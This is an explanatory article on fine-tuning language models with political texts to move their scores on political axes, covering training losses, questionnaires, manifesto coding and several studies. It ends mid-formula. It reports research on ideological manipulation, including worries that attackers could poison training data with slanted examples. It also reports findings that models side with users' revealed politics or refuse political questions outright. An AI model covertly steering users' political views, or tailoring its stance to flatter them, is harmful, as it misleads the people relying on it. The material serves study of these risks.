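# Fine-tuning language models on political texts to shift their opinions along a political axis

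## How a model is trained on political text and placed on a political axis

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every word that could come next. Fine-tuning changes those probabilities by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Since at least 2022, researchers have fine-tuned models on political material, including party election platforms (called manifestos in most of Europe), parliamentary speeches, candidates' statements, partisan journalism and social media posts. They then measure whether the model's answers have moved along a political axis, a line that orders positions, for example from economic left to right or from socially liberal to conservative.

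In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The test is a 62-statement online questionnaire with an economic score from -10 (left) to +10 (right), and GPT-4.1 scored -8.38. They then fine-tuned the model on right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. The right-leaning answer to that question is that taxes on capital income and corporate profits are especially costly to the economy and that taxes on consumption are preferable. The left-leaning answer, used to train a separate copy, is that taxing capital income and wealth is essential to a progressive tax system. After the right-leaning training, the model scored -4.00, which is still left of centre.

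Researchers fine-tune models on political text for different reasons. Graham and colleagues wanted to know whether a business might accidentally change a model's politics by adapting it with harmless-looking material. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, worried that attackers might slip slanted examples into training data and that annotators might write their own leanings into it. Other researchers want a model they can question in place of a party or an online community.

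Some researchers have set out to build a partisan chatbot. In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) reported that ChatGPT favoured higher taxes on the wealthy, and then fine-tuned a related OpenAI model, GPT Davinci, to favour low taxes, free markets and traditional social values. The training set contained 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers. Rozado built the resulting model, RightWingGPT, to show how cheaply a model can be customised in this way, with computing costs of less than $300.

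Two systems that drew press attention are less closely related to this work. An artist collective and an art association founded the Synthetic Party in Denmark in 2022. It uses language models to generate its programme from the publications of more than 200 Danish micro-parties. In 2024, China's cyberspace academy announced a model based on seven databases. Newsday reported that one of them was on Xi Jinping Thought, the president's official doctrine. The other six mostly concerned information technology, and Table.Media (2024) described the doctrine's role as secondary.

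### What the training does

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This training alone does not make the model answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it is likely to continue with a question about Germany (Timoneda, 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*). To get "Paris", developers add supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a given answer to a given prompt. Most of the political experiments use this technique with political answers.

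For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training minimises this quantity, the loss:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each term is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. These logarithms are never positive, so the minus sign in front makes the loss larger when the model gives the answer a lower probability. Suppose a training answer reads "taxes should be low" and the model gives "low" a probability of 0.2 after the first three words. That token adds 1.61 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.6, it adds 0.51. The program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) in small steps that reduce the loss. Graham and colleagues trained on their 200 examples four times, one example per step, so 800 steps were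 enough to produce the change in the tax experiment.

The formula doesn't refer to politics, so a model lowers its loss by learning whatever makes the training text predictable, including length, vocabulary and spelling as well as stance. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model of the time, on social media posts. When asked whether controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, the fine-tuned model replied "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy." It had learned the posts' lower case and brevity along with any political views they expressed.

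Political texts are also rarely written as answers to questions. A researcher can either train the model to continue the raw text or construct a prompt for each passage. Agiza and colleagues tried both. Raw text moved the Political Compass score less efficiently, so they had a larger model write, for each post, an instruction that the post could answer.

They also used preference training, which works on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. One of their right-leaning pairs answers a request to analyse President Biden's policies: the preferred answer describes devastating consequences for Americans, the rejected one positive consequences. Their method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

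L = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β (0.1 in this case) sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If the two answers share a topic and a style, they differ mostly in political slant, so in principle training on a pair isolates politics better than training on a single answer. Commercial developers also use preference training, with human raters who rank several answers to each prompt, and the models used as starting points for political experiments have usually already been trained this way.

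Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. In place of a weight matrix W, the model uses W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices, r (the rank) is their shared narrow dimension and α is a scaling constant. Agiza and colleagues used r = 16 and α = 32. At that rank, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is less than one per cent as many. Experiments on OpenAI's models use the company's fine-tuning service, and outsiders cannot see which weights it changes.

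### How a test turns answers into a position

A model's political opinion, as these experiments measure it, is a pattern in its answers. The word leaves open whether the model believes anything.

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, each answered on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website returns an economic score and a social score from -10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). To convert a model's output into answers, Graham and colleagues presented the four options as lettered choices, averaged each option's probability over two orderings, and submitted the most likely one. Because only the most likely option is submitted, a score can stay the same while the model's confidence in an answer falls, then jump when another option becomes more likely.

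Voting advice applications are election questionnaires that match a voter's answers with those of parties or candidates. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat lists 38 policy statements in its 2021 edition, and the user agrees, disagrees or stays neutral. An answer identical to a party's earns two points, an answer one step away earns one, and an opposite answer earns none, for a maximum of 76. The score measures closeness to real parties, which may not line up from left to right on every issue. *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (2026) reproduces a statement from a German questionnaire that the most left-wing and most right-wing parties both reject and the parties between them approve. The parties also serve as reference points for judging the size of a shift, which a political compass lacks. Before training, GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens (86 per cent). After training on right-leaning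 answers about economics, its agreement with the market-liberal FDP rose from 49 to 63 per cent, but the Greens remained its closest party at 75 per cent.

Both instruments need short answers to fixed statements. For free text, researchers use a second model as judge. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 label each answer left (-1), neutral (0) or right (+1) and averaged the labels. Agiza and colleagues had it grade answers from 0 (left) to 20 (right), while Graham and colleagues had GPT-4.1 use a reversed scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). A judge can have its own political slant, so careful studies compare its labels with human judgments. In Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, human reviewers found 58 of 60 machine-assigned labels correct.

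Researchers can also compare a model with people whose politics are on record. They can ask it to vote on real motions and count how often it sides with each party, or measure whose speeches its wording resembles. The choice of method affects the result. Timoneda cites a 2026 study by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

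### The shift

Whatever the instrument, the quantity of interest is the shift:

shift = score after fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning

When answers vary between runs, each score is an average over repeated runs. In the experiment on economics answers, Graham and colleagues trained one copy of the model on left-leaning text and another on matching right-leaning text. They trained a third copy on balanced textbook answers to the same 200 questions. All three copies started with a score of -8.38.

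| Training text | Economic score afterwards | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning answers | -4.00 | +4.38 |
| Balanced answers | -3.50 | +4.88 |
| Left-leaning answers | -10.00 | -1.62 |

The balanced answers moved the model slightly further right than the right-leaning answers did, so the top row alone is not clear evidence of an effect of right-leaning text. Graham and colleagues infer that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1's starting position. Fine-tuning on any text might also shift an extreme score, and distinguishing the two explanations requires a control text without political content. The most reliable result here is the 6.00-point gap between the right-trained and left-trained copies, because their training answers came from the same generator, in the same academic style, and differed in stance. Even that gap may understate the effect of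 stance, because the end of the scale limited the left-trained copy's shift to at most 1.62 points.

### Where models rest before training

The starting point therefore matters. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published audits, which place most models in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, economically left and socially liberal. In one 2026 audit, Sakhawat and colleagues gave 26 models three questionnaires, and 96.3 per cent of the placements fell in that quarter. GPT-4.1 is deep inside it, with an economic score of -8.38 and a social score of -8.10.

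In May 2026 Bućan and colleagues tested how far system prompts (instructions that an operator places ahead of a conversation) shift the political positions of seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They tested each model first with no special instructions and then with twelve prompts describing personas from radical left to hardline authoritarian. The choice of prompt accounted for about 88 per cent of the variation in economic scores and 93 per cent on the axis from progress to tradition, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3 per cent on either. The prompt's large share is partly a result of the design, because the team picked personas to span the whole political space. Sakhawat and colleagues held the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questions, and found that the choice of model explained over 90 per cent of the variation. The two results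 are compatible because models differ reliably when nobody steers them, but a paragraph of instructions has a much larger effect than those differences.

A user can steer a model's political answers without writing any instructions. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six commercial systems in which the user revealed their political identity in small talk before asking the political question. On abortion, GPT took each user's side, Google's Gemma refused everyone, and Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost nobody else. A model therefore has a default position only for a stated prompt and an anonymous user, and a shift in that position is meaningful only if both stay the same before and after training.

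The left-right axis also doesn't cover all the positions that models take. Alali and colleagues questioned nine models, including GPT-5, on 24 sensitive issues. The models took a side on nearly all of them, but many of the issues, such as the dispute between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean islands, have no obvious left or right side.

On economics questions outside the training set, fine-tuning shifted the model's answers only slightly more than prompting did. Graham and colleagues moved GPT-4.1 towards the right by 0.21 on their judge's 0-to-1 scale when they put five of the right-leaning training answers in the prompt, and by 0.26 when they fine-tuned it on all 200. The fine-tuned model, however, answers that way without examples in the prompt.

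### From text to position, and from score to position

Every experiment of this kind relies on two inferences. The first is from the training text to a political position: a researcher labels a text right-leaning and expects it to move a model right. The label usually comes from the source. Agiza and colleagues took right-leaning posts from Truth Social because of its conservative audience, then used a model to discard those that did not express the intended ideology. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, used ratings from the media-rating organisation AllSides to sort publications into left and right. Party platforms come with labels from the Manifesto Project, whose coders classify them sentence by sentence, though parties also write platforms to win votes. Text generated to lean left or right may not match its label either. When Chen and colleagues showed an annotator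 180 such answers written by GPT-4, the annotator marked 24 of them neutral.

The other inference is that a changed test score means a changed position, but a score can change for other reasons. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, asked models to rate political items on a scale up to 9. Before fine-tuning, the model put over 95 per cent of its probability on a single number for eight of nine questions. Afterwards the probability spread out, which by itself moves an average. A copy fine-tuned on preferences for southern sports teams rated gay marriage 1 out of 9, which counts as strong opposition on the questionnaire, but when asked to elaborate it wrote "Marriage equality is a basic human right". Tests can also rank the same models differently. Graham and colleagues reworded their right-leaning economics answers in a chattier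 tone but kept the arguments. This raised the compass score to +1.38, far to the right of the -4.00 that the academic wording produced, but their judge model rated the chatty version's effect on other topics as weaker.

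## What a party platform says about where a party stands

Political scientists inferred parties' positions from their platforms long before anyone trained language models on those texts. *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002) dates the main effort to 1979, when a group of researchers began collecting election programmes and coding them to estimate parties' policy preferences. The work continues as the Manifesto Project, whose researchers treat a platform as a party's only authoritative policy statement. The party as a whole adopts its platform, unlike a speech, which commits the politician who gives it. The project's coders have labelled over three million sentences in some 5,000 platforms, according to *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025).

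### From sentences to a left-right score

A coder, normally a trained native speaker, first divides the platform into quasi-sentences, each of which is a whole sentence or part of one that expresses a single policy proposition. "We will cut income tax and hire more nurses" contains two. The coder then puts each quasi-sentence into one of 56 categories or leaves it uncoded. Many categories record whether the statement is for or against something. For instance, the Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025) separates favourable from negative mentions of countries that have a special relationship with the party's own, such as former colonies in the British case.

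The project's left-right score, RILE, uses 26 of the categories. If R is the number of quasi-sentences in the 13 right-hand categories, L the number in the 13 left-hand ones and N the number in the whole platform, then

RILE = 100 × (R − L) / N

Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, list the categories, which fall into five rough groups.

| Subject | Left | Right |
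|---|---|---|
| Foreign affairs | Anti-imperialism; military: negative; peace; internationalism: positive | Military: positive |
| Freedom and government | Democracy | Freedom and human rights; constitutionalism: positive; political authority |
| Economy | Market regulation; economic planning; protectionism: positive; controlled economy; nationalisation | Free enterprise; incentives; protectionism: negative; economic orthodoxy |
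| Welfare and education | Welfare state expansion; education expansion | Welfare state limitation |
| Society | Labour groups: positive | National way of life: positive; traditional morality: positive; law and order; social harmony |

The score can range from -100 to +100, but nearly every platform falls between -50 and +50 because no party writes only about these subjects.

The other 30 categories, including environmental protection, European integration and multiculturalism, count for neither side. When a green party writes about climate change, its platform gets longer but no more left-wing. A promise of tariffs counts as left-wing whichever party makes it. Ceron, Blokker and Padó (2022), in *Optimizing text representations to capture (dis)similarity between political parties*, quote a sentence from the 2021 platform of Germany's Left party that accuses federal governments of letting private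 corporations and investors profit from health insurance premiums. The coder assigned it to the domain "political system". The only category in that domain that enters RILE is political authority, which counts as right-wing, so the socialist party's sentence counted either as right-wing or not at all.

Counting statements also ignores how strongly a party puts its case. Benoit and colleagues contrast Marx's line that capital, like a vampire, lives by sucking living labour with a 2019 promise by Britain's Liberal Democrats to set up a review of a "genuine Living Wage". Marx's line is clearly further left, but each counts as one statement. RILE might even score Marx's line as less left-wing, because the coding scheme's category for Marxist analysis is not among the 13 it counts as left.

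### Emphasis and position

Suppose a platform has 1,000 quasi-sentences, 220 in the right-hand categories and 140 in the left-hand ones. Its RILE is 100 × (220 − 140) / 1,000 = 8. The party then adds 1,000 quasi-sentences that the coder leaves uncoded. The total doubles and RILE falls to 4, so the party appears to have moved halfway to the centre, although it hasn't withdrawn or altered any promises. Real platforms contain far less uncodeable text (6.8 per cent on average), but statements in the 30 categories that RILE counts as neither left nor right have the same effect.

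Lowe and colleagues take N out of the calculation:

θ = ln((R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5))

For both versions of the platform, θ = ln(220.5 / 140.5), or about 0.45. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the formula defined when one count is zero. Lowe and colleagues measure importance separately, as ln((R + L + 1) / N), which falls from -1.02 for the shorter version to -1.71 for the longer one. The longer version has the same position on left-right issues but gives them half as large a share of its text.

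A logarithm also gives each extra statement less weight the more a party has already written on the subject. One more sentence against European integration barely changes the balance if the party already has 50 in favour and 20 against, but it is a plausible sign of a change in policy if the party has only 10 in favour and 4 against.

RILE was deliberately designed to depend on N. Ian Budge and colleagues, who developed the project's approach, held that "all party programmes endorse the same position, with only minor exceptions". For example, no party campaigns for crime or pollution. Under their saliency theory, parties compete by stressing the issues on which voters trust them. A party's position is therefore defined by how much it emphasises each issue, and a party that fills half its platform with other subjects really has become less left-wing or right-wing. Lowe and colleagues reply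 that the project's own coding scheme contains opposing categories for free trade, European integration and the welfare state, and that coders find plenty of text for both sides. Parties disagree even about the environment. The Danish Liberals' 1988 platform insisted that environmental policy should not leave Danish companies worse off than their foreign competitors.

A model fine-tuned on the full text of a party platform mostly learns which subjects the party stresses. But on a questionnaire, it has to agree or disagree with statements on a fixed list of subjects, some of which the platform never mentions.

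The log ratio has drawbacks too. A platform with two right-wing statements and no left-wing ones scores 1.61, much further right than a platform with 220 right-wing statements and 140 left-wing ones. A score of zero also does not mark the political centre, which depends on where the other parties in the country stand.

### Coding errors and outside checks

Both formulas depend on the coder choosing the right category. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, point out that nearly every platform is coded only once, by a single coder. When they had several trained coders apply the scheme to the same text, reliability was typically between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They call misclassification "a serious and systemic problem" and recommend a much simpler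 scheme.

Random coding errors shrink the measured differences between parties. If the coder in the example mislabeled a fifth of the statements on each side as belonging to the other, the counts would be 204 right-hand and 156 left-hand statements, and RILE would be 4.8 instead of 8. When researchers fine-tune models on coded platform sentences, the same errors become wrong labels in the training data.

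Laver, Benoit and Mikhaylov also co-wrote the log-ratio paper, so these two criticisms come from largely the same people. Flentje, König and Marbach (2017), in *Replication data for: Assessing the validity of the manifesto common space scores*, note that RILE has parties leapfrogging one another over time, which they consider implausible. *The Left-Right Ideology*, a project description from the Mannheim research centre MZES, objects that RILE applies one list to every country and period, although party competition keeps changing what "left" and "right" mean. Trastulli, in *Two is better than one?*, criticises the assumption that a single left-right scale is enough. The argument for a fixed list is that if researchers redrew it for each country, nobody could compare a Swedish score with an American one.

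RILE agrees with outside evidence better than these objections might suggest. In an expert survey, a dozen or more specialists on a country rate each party, using everything they know about it. Lowe and colleagues report that Benoit and Laver had earlier found a high correlation between RILE and experts' left-right ratings, and no bias. They suspect that errors even out across RILE's many categories, and narrower scales do worse.

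Benoit and colleagues' 2025 experiment helps separate faults in the coding from faults in the platforms. They had three 2024 language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) summarise 235 platforms in 21 languages on each of six issues, then score the summaries from 1 to 7. On most issues, the average score correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.87 to 0.92. Ratings from two random halves of an expert panel correlate at about 0.90, so there was little room for improvement. The Manifesto Project's hand-coded scores agreed less well with the experts' ratings on all six issues. Since both methods started from the same platforms, this difference suggests that much of the error in the hand-coded scores comes from coding and counting.

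The platforms themselves were misleading on decentralisation and the environment. Experts placed parties across the whole scale on both issues, but almost every platform favoured decentralisation and most favoured environmental protection. Benoit and colleagues infer that parties play down unpopular positions for strategic reasons. A model fine-tuned on such a platform could learn to favour environmental protection even though experts regard the party as hostile to it.

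### Declarations, conduct and voters

Even a perfect score would describe only the position a party declares. A researcher who wants a model to represent how the party's legislators act or what its voters think needs separate evidence.

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017), the largest study of whether parties keep their promises, checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that entered government were highly likely to fulfil their pledges, and significantly more likely than parties that stayed out. Parties governing alone were the most likely to do so. Within coalitions, a pledge was more likely to be fulfilled if the party held the chief executive's post or if a partner had promised something similar. The same sentence is therefore a better guide to policy in one party's platform than in another's.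 The study covers only promises specific enough to check, which leaves out much of what platforms contain.

Individual politicians' words can track their votes closely. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2024) had language models rate 100 tweets by each of 98 US senators from left to right. For the best models, the senators' average ratings correlated above 0.90 with positions estimated from their Senate votes. A platform can't show such differences between members because it is one text for the whole party, and it leaves out disagreements that speeches reveal.

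A party's platform can differ widely from its voters' views. The 2016 Republican platform, which the party kept until 2024, called for a constitutional amendment to protect human life before birth. In an April 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 41 per cent of Republicans and people leaning Republican thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases. A model that reproduced the platform would misrepresent the views of roughly two in five of them.

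### The American platforms of 2020 and 2024

The Republicans' 2016 platform lasted eight years because the party did not write a new one in 2020. That August, its national committee resolved to keep the platform and declared its support for President Trump's agenda. The Democrats adopted a new platform of about 90 pages.

This leaves no good way to build a matching pair of training texts for 2020. The 2016 platform's attacks on "the current Administration" were aimed at Barack Obama's, but under a 2020 date they would read as attacks on Trump's. The committee's resolution is short and contains hardly any policy. Substituting another Republican document is also risky. Benoit, Laver and colleagues (2012) warn in *How to scale coded text units without bias* that treating other documents as genuine platforms introduces serious error into estimates of party positions.

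Both parties produced new platforms in 2024, but the Republican one had 16 pages and the Democratic one about 90. If a researcher turns every sentence into a training example, the model trained on the Democratic platform gets several times as much training. Cutting the Democratic text to the same length would even out the training, but the researcher would then have to decide which subjects to drop.

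A shorter platform also gives a less certain estimate of a party's position. Lowe and colleagues estimate the variance of the log ratio as 1/(R + 0.5) + 1/(L + 0.5). For the platform with 220 right-hand and 140 left-hand statements, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.24 to 0.66. For a platform a sixth as long with nearly the same balance, 37 against 23, it runs from -0.05 to 0.98. That interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish which side has more weight.

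The Republican platform opens with 20 promises in capital letters, and a model can lower its loss by learning the capitals, much as Agiza and colleagues' model picked up the lower case of social media posts. The platform also calls for tariffs on foreign goods and promises not to cut Social Security or Medicare. Tariffs are left-wing under RILE's categories, and the promise on benefits probably is too, so these sentences would get one label by party and another by content. The Democrats drafted their platform before Joe Biden withdrew from the race and adopted it when Kamala Harris was already the candidate, without removing its references to Biden's second term.

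### Placing platforms with language models

If language models can place a platform accurately, researchers can check a training text before they use it. Le Mens and Gallego asked models to rate every sentence of 18 British platforms from 1987 to 2010 on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), then averaged the ratings for each platform. The averages from the best models of May 2024 correlated above 0.90 with ratings by political scientists. Giving a model the whole platform in one prompt worked less well. Benoit and colleagues also got worse results when they left out the summaries and asked for a score directly.

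A model might recognise a party and score it by its reputation instead of the text. To test this, Benoit and colleagues deleted party names from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated with the old at 0.99, so names alone did not explain the result, though the model could still have recognised parties from their distinctive policies.

*Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology* (Ncib, 2025) compared 12 models and model variants on the economic sentences of the same British platforms. Some were small classifiers that Ncib fine-tuned on 1,000 expert-labeled sentences. The correlations with expert ratings look very different within parties than across all 18 platforms.

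| Model | All platforms | Conservative | Labour | Liberal Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | -0.21 |
| POLITICS (fine-tuned) | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 0.76 | 0.38 | -0.26 | 0.72 |

The first column mostly reflects the distance between Labour and the Conservatives, which is easy to detect. The other columns show whether a model follows one party's movements from election to election. The weak results for Labour come from the small fine-tuned classifiers, while GPT-4o did almost perfectly on Labour and failed on the Conservatives. With only six platforms per party, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so most of these figures are compatible with no relationship. GPT-4o's correlation for the Conservatives rose from 0.09 to 0.84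 when Ncib used crowd workers' ratings as the benchmark.

Two of Ncib's other findings are relevant to training. One classifier, DistilBART, relied heavily on party names. "Labour" was among the words most typical of sentences it labeled left-wing, and "conservatives" was among those most typical of sentences it labeled right-wing. When Ncib applied the fine-tuned POLITICS model to sentences from House of Commons speeches, its F1 score for right-wing sentences (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) dropped from 0.49 to 0.26. What a model learns from platforms may not carry over even to another kind of text by the same parties.

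Asking a model to imitate the Manifesto Project's coders has worked less well than asking it for a position. In *Using Generative AI to Calculate Party Positions*, Caliskan, Huang and colleagues (2024) had five older models assign categories to 140,432 text segments from 84 platforms. The best, ChatGPT 3.5, produced RILE scores that correlated with the official ones at 0.86, but all five models placed parties closer to the centre than the official scores did. The paper puts the average difference at 73.64 per cent, which misreads its regressions. They imply that official scores were about 1.74 times the models' scores, so the models' scores were about 42 per cent less extreme. The paper's list of RILE categories also differs from the project's and counts freedom and human rights as both left and right. If the calculation used that list, it explains some of the difference between the models'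 scores and the official ones.

### Unequal familiarity with parties' texts

Two platforms of equal length and clarity can still differ as training material, because a model may predict one better than the other before any fine-tuning. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measures this with perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits of surprise per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Supervised fine-tuning reduces this same average surprise, apart from the base of the logarithm.

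They tested ten Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on platforms published since 2018, after matching the parties' texts for length. In each of ten languages, they ranked five families of parties by how well a model predicted their texts, giving 4 points to the best-predicted family and 0 to the worst. If a model predicted all five families' texts equally well, each family would average 2 points.

| Party family | Average points, range across models |
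|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

Nationalist platforms ranked last almost everywhere, and social democratic ones usually ranked first. The ranking did not run steadily from left to right, though, because conservative platforms ranked above those of liberals and the further left. In Portugal, with Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model without instruction tuning, texts from the platforms of the far-right party Chega averaged 141 bits and those from the Socialists averaged 117. PAN, a small party devoted to animals and nature, had the lowest average, at 113.

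The pattern is less clear in European Parliament speeches. The same Llama model had similar perplexities on the social democrats (17.7), the centre-right (17.8) and a Eurosceptic group to their right (17.9), but a higher one on the Greens (21.0). Perplexity can't separate the effect of a party's opinions from that of its vocabulary or the names it mentions. Large parties' platforms may also have been more common in the models' original training data. Instruction tuning hardly changes the pattern, since perplexities before and after it correlated at 0.97 or higher on the parliamentary speeches.

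In a paired design, the two copies of a model start with different losses on their training texts. A copy trained on a nationalist platform has more to learn than one trained on a social democratic platform, and some of what it learns will be names and turns of phrase. If its answers then move further, the size of the shift reflects both the model's unfamiliarity with the text and the distance between the parties.

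## Training on sentences from the Democratic and Republican platforms

The closest case to training on American party platforms is *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?* (2025), in which Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos of the University of Cyprus fine-tuned three small open models towards five positions: progressive-left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative-right. The definitions of these positions depend as much on willingness to compromise as on policy. The progressive-left example is an immediate ban on fossil fuels, while the left-wing example is a gradual transition to renewable energy. Two parties' platforms can't supply five positions, so the team used platform sentences to separate left from right and statements by individual politicians to make the finer distinctions.

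### From platform sentence to cloze

The team took 819 sentences from a Democratic platform and 718 from a Republican one, all in the Manifesto Project's annotated collection. Each sentence is about a specific policy. The similar numbers keep the amount of training on each party's text roughly equal. The team then removed words from each sentence to make a cloze, and the model learns to fill in the missing words.

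A program converts the sentences in four steps. It first removes stray characters and punctuation, then tags each word's part of speech to find first-person pronouns such as "we" and "our". Next, it looks for a verb or adverb after the pronoun, which suggests that the sentence expresses an opinion. Finally, it replaces the phrase it has found with a blank.

The appendix contains one real example, a 19-word passage from the Republicans' 2016 platform. It begins "We support amending the Antiquities Act of 1906" and asks for Congress to have the right to approve new national monuments, which the act lets presidents designate. Under the four-step rule, the blank should replace "we support", but the cloze that Paschalides and colleagues print keeps "we" and removes "support", "right" and "approve". The model receives the sentence with these gaps and has to write it out in full.

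In other examples, the blanks replace policy words. One sentence in the paper is "We believe in a ___ approach to economic policy that prioritizes ___ over ___", and the right-leaning answer fills the blanks with "free-market", "individual liberty" and "government intervention".

The choice of blanks determines what the model can learn. In the Antiquities Act example, the model can copy 16 of the 19 words from the prompt. Once it has learned to copy, it can reduce its loss further only by predicting the other three. "Support" is an easy guess whatever the policy, because platforms mostly list things the party favours, so clozes that remove such words mainly teach the model to endorse policies. To guess "free-market", the model has to learn which economic policy goes with which party, so clozes like this teach a party's vocabulary and some of its positions. The published descriptions don't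 show which kind is more common among the 1,537 platform clozes.

The poster also gives much larger cloze counts: 6,843 left-leaning, 2,093 centrist and 4,728 right-leaning. These exactly match the paper's counts of question-and-answer pairs for three of the positions, so they are probably a copying error.

Neither party's platform is centrist, so the team used GPT-4o to write the centrist sentences. They asked for 30 sentences on each of 25 policies, which makes 750, although the paper reports 800. The only example in the prompt was the Republican sentence about the Antiquities Act. The centrist clozes therefore follow a Republican sentence in their phrasing and depend on a single model for what counts as centrist.

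### From politicians' statements to opinions

Politicians' statements supplied many more training examples than the platforms did. The team collected 250,760 statements by 447 politicians on 65 topics from OnTheIssues.org, which compiles politicians' views from speeches, newspapers and press releases. Many are fragments, such as "Abolish the death penalty," which GPT-4o rewrote as "I believe the death penalty should be abolished." GPT-4o then generated a neutral question, "What is your stance on the death penalty?" The question and the rewritten statement served as the prompt and answer for supervised fine-tuning.

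The team instructed GPT-4o to turn votes and survey results into opinions as well, so a vote cast as part of a bargain could appear in the training data as a politician's personal belief.

Each rewritten statement was given the same ideological label as the politician who made it, whatever its content. The study's preprint, *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025), gives dates for several of Joe Biden's statements on abortion. His position was "allow women to choose, but no federal funding" in 2007 and "unequivocal support for abortion rights" by 2019. Labeling by politician treats both statements as equally good examples of the same ideology.

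### Sorting politicians by the bills they co-sponsor

To place the politicians, the team used a method from GovTrack, a website that follows the US Congress. It relies on co-sponsorship, the practice of adding one's name to another member's bill. The calculation starts from a table with a row and a column for every legislator. Each cell counts how often the legislator in the row co-sponsored bills by the legislator in the column, and the diagonal counts the bills that each legislator introduced. An invented Congress of four members might look like this:

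| | A's bills | B's bills | C's bills | D's bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A technique called singular value decomposition breaks the table down into patterns, strongest first. The strongest pattern here gives all four members the same value, 0.5, because they are equally active. The second gives A and B 0.5 and C and D -0.5, separating the two camps even though the calculation uses no information about party or policy. In real data from four to six years of Congress, the second pattern usually matches the left-right axis. The ideology score is this pattern rescaled to run from 0 (left) to 1 (right). For example, Kamala Harris scores 0.066.

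A clustering algorithm then divided the scores into five groups, with boundaries at 0.22, 0.39, 0.64 and 0.85. The groups matched GovTrack's labels well (0.82 on an index where 1 is a perfect match), but GovTrack also uses sponsorship data, so this is not an independent check.

The score measures reasonably well which colleagues a legislator works with. It distinguishes less well between progressive-left and left-wing, as the team defines them, because a legislator who wants gradual change can co-sponsor the same bills as one who wants immediate change. After sorting, cleaning and removing duplicates, the team had 21,818 question-and-answer pairs.

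### Ranked statements and bills

In a third exercise, the model had to rank five statements on one topic, one from each position, from most to least agreeable. On Obamacare, the progressive-left ranking starts with universal not-for-profit health care and ends with opposition to Obamacare and a preference for private insurance.

The team didn't pick the five statements at random. It grouped statements by topic and similarity, then searched for sets with a high value of

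score = Σ w(i, j) × c(i, j), summed over all pairs of statements

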